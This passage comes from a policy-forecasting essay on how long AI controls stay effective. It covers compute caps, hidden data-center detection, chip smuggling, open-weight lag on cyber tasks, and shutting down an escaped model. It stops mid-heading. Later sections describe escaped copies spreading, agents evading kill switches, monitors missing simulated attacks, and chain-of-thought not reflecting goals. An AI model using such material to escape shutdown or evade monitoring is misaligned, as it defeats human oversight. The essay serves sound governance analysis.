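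*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for a given capability varies by up to 61 times between developers because of their own technologies. If the compute needed falls 3× a year, a 61× difference equals nearly four years of progress. A secret project that knew only public methods could be that far behind the best company, unless it hired that company's staff or stole its methods.

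### Advances that work only at large scale

The 2024 study implied that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient in roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They removed innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

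Larger gains came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It was about 8-fold at one standard of performance and 29-fold at a stricter one, and the researchers extrapolate to 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, they can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, most of it from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data.

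Some of what other studies count as yearly progress may therefore come from larger training budgets, and that part would stop if a cap froze those budgets. A small hidden project would also gain less from the same discoveries. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments went no higher than about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions concern runs 100,000 times as large. Ho adds that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily.

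His 2024 study found no compelling evidence that modern methods could make extremely small models perform as well as much larger ones. This weakens the fear that a dangerous model will soon fit on one consumer graphics card, because that fear depends on compute requirements continuing to fall at the historical rate at every scale.

My reading of these results in forecasting terms is that no single rate fits every closing event.

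A reasonable starting estimate is that the compute needed to reproduce a model others can already study and learn from falls by a factor of 10 to 20 a year. For the first dangerous model on a small hidden cluster, a factor of 2 to 3 a year fits the evidence better, although nobody has measured that case directly.

### What could slow the rate

Barnett thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on AI research. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so rivals might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret programme. This monitoring would be less effective if researchers moved to countries that refuse to cooperate, or if states kept inspectors out of classified programmes.

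A cap on compute might also slow algorithmic research. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) reports experiments on a small version of GPT-2, in which three improvements that help at any scale together made the model about 3.5 times as efficient. Its review of earlier research found that advances that need a lot of compute to show their value, chiefly the transformer, gave gains of 10× to 50× or more. Researchers who can't run large experiments may never recognise the next such advance.

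Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now takes dozens or hundreds of H100s. The draft treaty's 16-chip limit would rule out many of these experiments outside monitored facilities. Josephson still expects hardware controls to slow progress, not stop it. His own experiments tested only pre-training on a small model, and post-training research often needs less compute.

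### What could speed it up

The compute needed for a given capability could fall faster than it has in the past, mainly because AI may automate research. Scher and Thiergart note that algorithmic progress comes from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may take over relatively early. If it does, restrictions on human researchers would do little to slow that progress.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025, and on about 8 percent a year later. This rise is a sign of faster engineering on one project, but it doesn't show that the compute needed for a given capability is falling any faster.

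Whether automation would cause a runaway acceleration depends on how much extra research improves efficiency. Economists describe this with a number r, defined so that each doubling of all research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. AI systems that improve AI research could set off faster and faster progress if r is above 1, but the process fades if r is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho notes that many of them are based on progress of 3× a year, so using 10× instead would raise r. But the estimates also include gains that may have come from larger training runs rather than research, and correcting for that would lower r.

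Ho now thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than he did before his review, but he still gives roughly a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold gain in a single year. Phil Trammell, also writing for Epoch AI, adds that the need to divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results could limit even millions of automated researchers.

An acceleration in AI progress might be hard to confirm quickly. In 2025, Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their capability scale could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. It usually detected the doubling within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations in which the pace had not changed.

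## When control of computing hardware stops working

Controls on computing hardware fail when the compute needed for a dangerous model drops below their enforcement breaking point. For example, a measure with a breaking point of 10,000 chips fails once such a model can be trained on fewer.

### The three tasks and which one fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten give inspectors the tasks of controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. These tasks follow from the principle that any hardware that could be used to break an agreement must be under control.

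Known chips stay controllable even when dangerous models need very little compute. Inspectors can monitor each building and, if they still have doubts, have its chips switched off or its power cut. This costs more as more people become able to break the rules, but each chip is no harder to watch than before.

Tracking new chips also remains effective, because so few companies make them. In the worst case, governments could halt production. Stealing enough chips from a shipment gets easier as the number needed falls, but tracking doesn't suddenly fail at a particular cluster size. Secret chip factories might become practical if simpler chips were enough to train a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

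Control of computing hardware stops working when hidden chips become too hard to find. Smaller sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave less paperwork. There are also far more buildings of that size to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 MW.

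The number of employees matters because people may be the best source of information about a hidden site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats ruling out hidden data centers as a separate goal from checking known ones. Three of its six verification layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they work. A whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

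If governments track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Each year of delay adds to the chips they would have to find.

### What inspectors can find now

A large site gives itself away mainly by its cooling equipment and power use. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|
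| 10,000 | 10 MW | A large cooling plant, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-meter container |

Inspectors can find most of the largest sites, but smaller ones are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centers in satellite images. It identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW.

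Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure rests on this one piece of open research. The research shows that sites of that size can be detected, but doesn't show that smaller sites are undetectable. Four missed data centers are also a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than any published study.

The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They call this range very uncertain. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider a hidden site on the seabed less likely than one underground or disguised on land, but they don't rule it out.

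Counting chips gives another limit on how much hardware could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips but has located the facilities housing only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total. (The unit appears to be H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, with an estimated 16 million in operation.) The search covered only large data centers, so a broader one would find more.

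The untraced chips include 1.1 million attributed to China and 3.4 million whose owners are either smaller companies or unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to stay unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is not very firm, because in April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its "Other" category by around a million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the bound itself.

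You can know who owns a chip without knowing what it is used for. Epoch AI records who owns chips but not who uses them, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use.

### From a breaking point to a date

To turn a breaking point into a date, a forecaster needs three numbers:

- C is the training compute a dangerous model needs now.
- F is the training compute that the largest undetected site can deliver in one run.
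- r is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year.

After t years, the model needs C / r^t. The window closes when this equals F, so r^t = C / F. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

t = ln(C / F) / ln(r)

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 10²⁷ FLOP, that a run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could then deliver:

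F = 10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model needs about 29 times as much. With catch-up progress of threefold a year, the window closes after ln(29) / ln(3), or about 3.1 years. The table gives the closing time in years for three sizes of hidden site and four of the published rates of catch-up progress.

| Largest undetected site | F (FLOP) | 3× a year | 6× a year | 20× a year | 60× a year |
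|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 chips | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 100,000 chips | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The assumed speed per chip, about 40 percent of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision, is reasonable. Epoch AI assumes 30 percent in a similar example, which would add only about three months to the closing time at threefold a year.

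The value of C is much less certain, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. The assumed 10²⁷ FLOP is about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. At threefold a year, this assumption gives a window of 3.1 years for a 10,000-chip site. The window would be 1.0 year if the true figure were 10²⁶, and 5.2 years if it were 10²⁸. A tenfold error in C therefore moves the closing date by 2.1 years at threefold a year, but by only about nine months at twentyfold. If C is smaller than F, the formula gives a negative number, meaning the window has already closed.

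A tenfold change in the size of the largest undetected site has the same effect. Learning to find sites of 1,000 chips instead of 10,000 would gain inspectors 2.1 years if algorithmic progress were threefold a year, but only about seven months if it were sixtyfold.

The column to use depends on which event closes the window. If it is the first dangerous model on a small hidden cluster (a factor of 2 to 3 a year), the window for a 10,000-chip site closes after 3.1 to 4.9 years. If it is a copy of a model that others have already built (a factor of 10 to 20 a year), the window closes after 1.1 to 1.5 years.

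These are all closing times, so the latest time to start is earlier by the lead time. At threefold a year, a monitoring system that took three years to set up would be ready about a month before the window closed. At any of the faster rates, it would be ready too late.

### Longer training runs

A hidden project could also train for longer on the same chips. A developer normally has little reason to train for years, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about 4.5 months under current conditions, and would be about two years under a treaty that slowed progress in chips, methods and investment.

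A two-year run delivers 7.4 times as much compute as a 100-day run. At threefold a year, the two-year run could start after 1.2 years and the 100-day run after 3.1, but both would finish after about 3.3 years. Inspectors would need to find the site of the two-year run earlier, but would also have much longer to catch it in operation.

A longer training run saves the hidden project more time when algorithmic progress is slow. Rahman assumes a treaty would reduce algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the 100-day run would finish after 8.6 years and the two-year run after 5.4. Restricting research would still lengthen the window considerably, but a forecaster who assumed 100-day runs would overstate the gain by about three years.

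### Why a range works better than an average

Because r is uncertain, the closing date is too, and the uncertainty is lopsided. Anson Ho's guess for r is 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. For the 10,000-chip site, those rates give:

| Yearly factor | Closing time |
|---|---|
| 50× | 0.9 years |
| 10× | 1.5 years |
| 2× | 4.9 years |

The fast end of the interval moves the date about seven months earlier, and the slow end moves it more than three years later. The slow end has the larger effect because t depends on 1 / ln(r), which grows without limit as r approaches 1.

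This makes the mean a poor summary. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10 percent chance to very slow progress of 1.1-fold a year, which would keep the window open for 35 years. That scenario alone would contribute 3.5 years to the mean, but the median would barely change. If there were any chance that the compute needed would never fall, the mean would be infinite.

Quantiles avoid this problem because, with C and F fixed, a faster rate always means an earlier date. The 90th percentile for r therefore corresponds to the 10th percentile for the closing time. Ho's interval gives an 80 percent interval of 0.9 to 4.9 years, with a median of 1.5.

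If C is also uncertain, the forecaster has to combine the possible values of C and r. Suppose C is equally likely to be 10²⁶, 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ FLOP, r is equally likely to be 2, 10 or 50, and the two are independent. The nine combinations give closing times from about 0.3 to 8.2 years, with a median of 1.5 and a mean of 2.4. Six of the nine closing times are earlier than the mean, so a government that planned around the mean would be too late two times out of three.

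### Training across many small sites

So far, F has been the output of one site. If training is spread across many sites, the relevant limit becomes the total number of chips outside the inspectors' control.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits unmonitored sites to 16 H100-equivalents, which looks safe if each site works alone. Rahman, who works at MIRI alongside Scher's team, modeled what many such sites could do together and concludes that they could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold. The hardware to reach the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost under $2 million. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cost $31 million, but reaching 10²⁶ would cost $3.8 billion.

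Efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. Rahman estimates that his largest run, nominally 10²⁶ FLOP, would produce a model no better than one from an ordinary run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. His results also depend on a long extrapolation. The largest public run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the experiments behind his main efficiency estimates trained at most 16 copies of a model at once. He considers the conclusion about existing thresholds robust, but says the exact numbers are very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

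Distributed training makes the untraced chips more important. Suppose one project controlled a million of them and lost nine-tenths of their work to inefficiency, roughly the loss Rahman's model implies for its largest run. The project would have the same output as one site of 100,000 chips, and the window would close after about a year at threefold progress. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates a smaller loss, about five-sixths for 10,000 sites, which would close the window after six months.

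One project is unlikely to control all those chips. Difficulty gathering enough hardware also holds back public projects that train models over the internet. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in their largest runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but at the end of 2025 it was still about a thousandth of that used for the largest models. Epoch AI thinks these projects are unlikely to catch up this decade.

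Under a cap, however, such a network wouldn't need to catch up with today's frontier. Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home, a volunteer network for studying proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak, which is 20 times the draft treaty's cap. A state or a rich company wouldn't have to depend on volunteers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Most of the closing times above are much shorter because they apply to a fixed capability, which gets cheaper every year, while frontier runs keep growing.

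Rahman does not think distributed training makes control hopeless. Distributed training wastes compute, so a project needs more chips than it would at a single site, which makes a good chip registry harder to evade. He also favours whistleblower programmes and limits on the memory of unregistered clusters, but doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help much.

### Chips that have already been smuggled

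US export controls show how well chip tracking works in practice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3 percent of the world's AI compute.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales and gives about 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but both involve a lot of guesswork. For the first method, Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The allegations total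 almost 300,000, and two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that.

Trade records provide some further evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls this pattern consistent with smuggling, but it does not prove it.

The central estimate implies enough chips for 66 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. That figure overstates the immediate danger, because the chips are spread among many buyers. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. But clusters of that size are the hardest to find, and distributed training could eventually connect them.

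Chips smuggled into China aren't necessarily hidden from its government. Selling them is legal there, and if China joined a treaty, it could require their owners to declare them. The smuggling figures are therefore better evidence of how many chips can escape a tracking system than of how many would stay hidden once China joined. Whether China would declare them all depends on its incentives under the treaty.

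### How the concentrated supply chain helps

The window lasts longer because chip production is concentrated in a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

A competing supply chain would take years to build. Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge chip factory takes 4 to 5 years, a data center takes 1 to 2 years, and buying tens of thousands of chips takes about six months. Governments would probably notice a new factory before it was finished, but a hidden project that could still buy chips might be running within months.

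China has the strongest alternative, but it remains small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks memory. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory shortage should ease by 2030, though Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

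A small share of production can still be a lot of chips. If Nvidia made 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, 4 percent would be 400,000, or 40 times the size of a site that inspectors can usually find.

Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI later reported that their share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. A government that could inspect those five companies would cover most of the world's AI compute, but the remaining 29 percent would still be nearly 6 million H100-equivalents.

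The benefit of controlling supply shows up in the formula. If the largest hidden cluster grows by a factor of g each year, the closing time becomes:

t = ln(C / F) / (ln(r) + ln(g))

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a hidden project kept getting the same small share of that supply, its cluster would grow at about the same rate. If the project started with 10,000 chips and algorithms improved threefold a year, the window would close after 1.7 years. If governments stopped the project from getting new chips, its cluster would not grow (g = 1) and the window would last 3.1 years. Tracking new chips would therefore add about 1.4 years in this example, even if inspectors never found the hidden site.

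## How soon a capability reaches models that anyone can copy

Governments control hardware to keep anyone from training a dangerous model. If a company trains one anyway, a government can order the company to withhold it, or to recall it if customers already have access. Such an order works only while the company holds every copy and nobody else has an equivalent, so it stops working once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

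Forecasters can estimate that date by adding a lag:

closing date = date a closed model first shows the capability + delay until an open-weight model matches it

Outsiders can use a closed model only through servers its developer controls. Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous capability in March 2027 and open-weight models follow five months later. The window for containing that capability then closes in August 2027. This method needs no separate estimate of training compute or algorithmic progress, because the delay already reflects both. It assumes that open-weight developers will keep catching up and keep publishing their models' weights.

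### Measuring the delay with a general index

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than it. The average gap between the two dates was four months. Emberson (2025), in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, found an average lag of around three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

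"Not clearly better" is a lenient standard, because the open model counts as a match if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the benchmark data. If its central score had to be higher than the closed model's, the gap would be six months. The difference in scores also suggests a gap longer than four months. It averaged 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

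*How far behind are open models* uses another method, measuring the time between a closed model first reaching a given benchmark score and an open-weight model doing the same. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. Across 17 benchmarks, the current lag is 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on.

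Both methods measure gaps that open-weight models have already closed, but a forecaster wants to know how long today's gaps will last. If a closed model improves by an unusually large amount, the next gap could be longer than any in the data.

The newest estimate is shorter than the earlier ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The 93-day figure is the one to use, because options for containing a capability end when the first open-weight model matches it.

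### Measuring it for one kind of danger

A general index averages many skills, but a government may worry about only one. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

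AISI estimates that the overall lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns against drawing inferences about other capabilities. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports that warning. It finds that the model matched a four-month-old closed model on cyber tasks but only a six-month-old one overall. Neither figure would be a safe guide to the lag for capabilities such as helping to build biological weapons.

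AISI also cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would match them between August and November. Kimi K3, released in July, was still well short of that level. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

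In October, Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. That lag is at the long end of AISI's range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research estimate of 5.7 months. The cyber estimates agree fairly well, but they don't settle whether the lag is shrinking.

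### Why a benchmark match may overstate real capability

Tuning for well-known tests can make models that anyone can copy look closer to the frontier than they are. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind, using tests that included some non-public ones. CAISI chose its tests in advance, ran the model on its own rented servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a faulty setup probably doesn't explain the difference.

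A single benchmark can be even more misleading about how far a model lags. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading US models at finding known security flaws. The same model was 6 to 7 months behind on Lee and Barry's broader index.

A model may also match the best closed models' score once but reach it less reliably. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best closed models did so in 6 or 7. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise finds that the remaining gap is less in basic knowledge than in keeping a long operation going. The simulated network had no active defenders. On a real network, defenders might catch an attacker during the failed attempts.

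I wouldn't lengthen the forecast much on these grounds, though. Failed attempts are cheap, at about $46 for one run of the simulated attack with GLM-5.2, by AISI's estimate. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, but a determined attacker would. The longer lags on private tests give a better estimate of when an open-weight model will really be as good, but the shorter lags are safer for deciding when defences must be ready.

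### When the model runs on ordinary hardware

Publishing a model's weights doesn't immediately let everyone run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 40 high-end gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each.

The model's weights would not quite fit in the memory of 16 H100s, the most hardware the draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites. But they would fit easily on 16 H200s, which compute at the same speed and have more memory. A limit based only on computing speed could therefore miss clusters able to run such a model.

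Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. Combined with AISI's range, this suggests that the weights of an equivalent model become public after 4 to 7 months, and that one able to run on a home computer follows by about month 12. A government that could monitor every sizeable cluster might keep partial control for 5 to 8 months after the weights become public. These timings are rough because the consumer-hardware figure is older and describes general performance, not cyberattacks.

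### A worked example

Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous capability at month 0, the government learns of it at month 2, and a defence then takes 6 months to deploy. If open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model will have the capability between months 4 and 7, before the defence is ready at month 8.

The table shows what would happen if the government learned sooner or had prepared part of the defence in advance.

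| Case | Defence ready | With a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government learns at month 2; defence takes 6 months | Month 8 | 4 months late | 1 month late |
| Developer reports at once; defence takes 6 months | Month 6 | 2 months late | 1 month to spare |
| Government learns at month 2; defence takes 3 months | Month 5 | 1 month late | 2 months to spare |
| Developer reports at once; defence takes 3 months | Month 3 | 1 month to spare | 4 months to spare |

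Only the last case leaves a usable window at every lag from 4 to 7 months. If every lag in that range were equally likely, immediate reporting alone would give the government a one-in-three chance of being ready in time. The table includes no time for officials to decide, so each month of debate would reduce every margin by a month.

A recall has a different deadline because it needs no new defences. In the first case, the government could order one at month 2 and keep the capability out of circulation for 2 to 5 months. The order wouldn't stop other developers from training an equivalent, but it might slow them if they were distilling the closed model. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggest in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that GLM-5.2 may have been distilled from two US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models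 by a wide margin* reports a similar accusation by US science adviser Michael Kratsios against Kimi's developer, Moonshot. Neither claim is proven. If they are true, part of the lag starts only when a closed model goes on sale, and withholding the model would gain more time than recalling it.

### Theft, leaks and decisions not to publish

Theft can close the window long before an open-weight model catches up. If someone steals the weights at month 1 and posts them online, the lag no longer matters. If an estimate of the lag is correct, it gives the latest date the window could close. The expected date is earlier, because the weights might be stolen or leaked first.

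Suppose the chance of a public leak is 2 percent each month. Over a lag of 4 to 7 months, the chance that the weights leak before the lag ends is 8 to 13 percent. Nobody has measured the real monthly chance. Barnett points out that thieves may steal the weights before the authorities begin watching the developer, and that the developer's own staff could extract the weights from secure hardware more easily than outsiders could.

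A recall's effect also depends on who gets the copy. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights and keeps them secret, a recall can still keep the model from criminals, but not from that service. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop a small group from spreading a copy, though they would struggle to confirm that they had succeeded.

Open-weight developers can also lengthen the lag by withholding or delaying the release of weights. Edwards and Emberson's data list some of Alibaba's Qwen models as available only through a server. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work. A few companies produce the best open-weight models, so past lags could be a poor guide to future ones if two or three of those companies changed policy.

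### Using the delay to strengthen defences

Even if a capability will spread anyway, the delay is useful as an adaptation buffer, which is time to prepare for the capability's arrival. AISI describes the cyber lag as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to act before attackers can use similar models without safeguards. Defenders could, for example, use a closed model to find and fix flaws in their own software. A full recall would take that tool away from them, so a government that wanted to use the buffer would do better to restrict the model to trusted defenders.

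Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, whom the article also quotes, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. He thinks developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all.

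Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical software flaws in October 2026 that observers named "Black October". He takes reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now fixing flaws. But a fix that takes time to reach users can show attackers where to strike in the meantime. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

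In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put more weight on keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They recommend tracking AI chips, protecting weights from theft and building safeguards into AI services, much as governments restrict the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. Their approach is compatible with using a buffer, because better protection of weights makes the buffer less likely to end early.

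The case for relying on a buffer is strongest when a known defence exists and defenders can deploy it faster than the capability spreads. A large software company may manage that, but a hospital with old equipment may not. The case is weakest for a model that could help build a dangerous successor, because nobody has a defence ready against that.

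## How long an emergency shutdown would still work

If a dangerous model starts acting before any defence is ready, governments will have to try to shut it down. Their chances depend mainly on where its copies are.

| Where the model runs | What the authorities could do | What closes the window |
|---|---|---|
| In its developer's data centers | Have the developer switch it off | A copy leaves, or vital services can no longer do without the model |
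| At known outside hosts | Have each host switch it off, or cut the host's network connection or power | There are too many hosts to reach in time |
| At unknown places | Search for copies, or disrupt the networks and hardware they might use | Copies spread faster than anyone can remove them |

After an escape, the authorities have only hours or days to act before copies of the AI spread beyond their reach. The containment window closes when even their fastest response would be too slow, which could be years from now.

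### Inside the developer's data centers

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under pressure from the US government. An Anthropic source says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take them down. Officials failed to persuade the company, and the White House sent a letter at about 5:30 p.m. Willison (2026), whose script was sending Fable 5 a message every minute, got his last answer just before 10 p.m. The withdrawal took about nine hours from the first call, half of them after the letter.

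That figure is useful for the case where a developer argues and then cooperates. But it comes from one user's log, and ending customers' access doesn't stop a company from running a model internally. It also leaves out detection, because officials had already decided they wanted the models withdrawn.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced a much shorter limit for its own training runs and evaluations. The company says its new monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and that staff must then pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm (Fortune, 2026). Axios reports that OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

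The hour begins only when the monitoring raises an alert, so a rule about responding quickly doesn't help against an attack that never triggers one. OpenAI's tools read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but Fortune notes that this isn't always an accurate guide to the model's goals. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with 10 trials of each. Axios reports that half of the attacks went undetected in all 10 trials, and only eight were caught every time.

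### At known outside hosts

A developer can sometimes stop agents that are running on other people's machines. Many agents are ordinary programs that send each request to a model in the developer's data center, so they stop working when the developer switches off the model. Switching it off doesn't stop agents that use a complete copy of the weights hosted elsewhere.

The owner of an outside machine may have its own tools for stopping an agent. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single agent or a company's entire account and block the passwords and keys the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but the operator still has to know the agent is there.

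The number of hosts matters because one surviving copy may be enough to restart the spread. Suppose each host has a 95 percent chance of switching off its copy within a day, independently of the others. The chance that all succeed is 77 percent with 5 hosts and 36 percent with 20. If all 20 hosts rent from the same cloud company, the chance may be much higher, since one order to that company could shut down every copy.

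### Delays in detecting and attributing an attack

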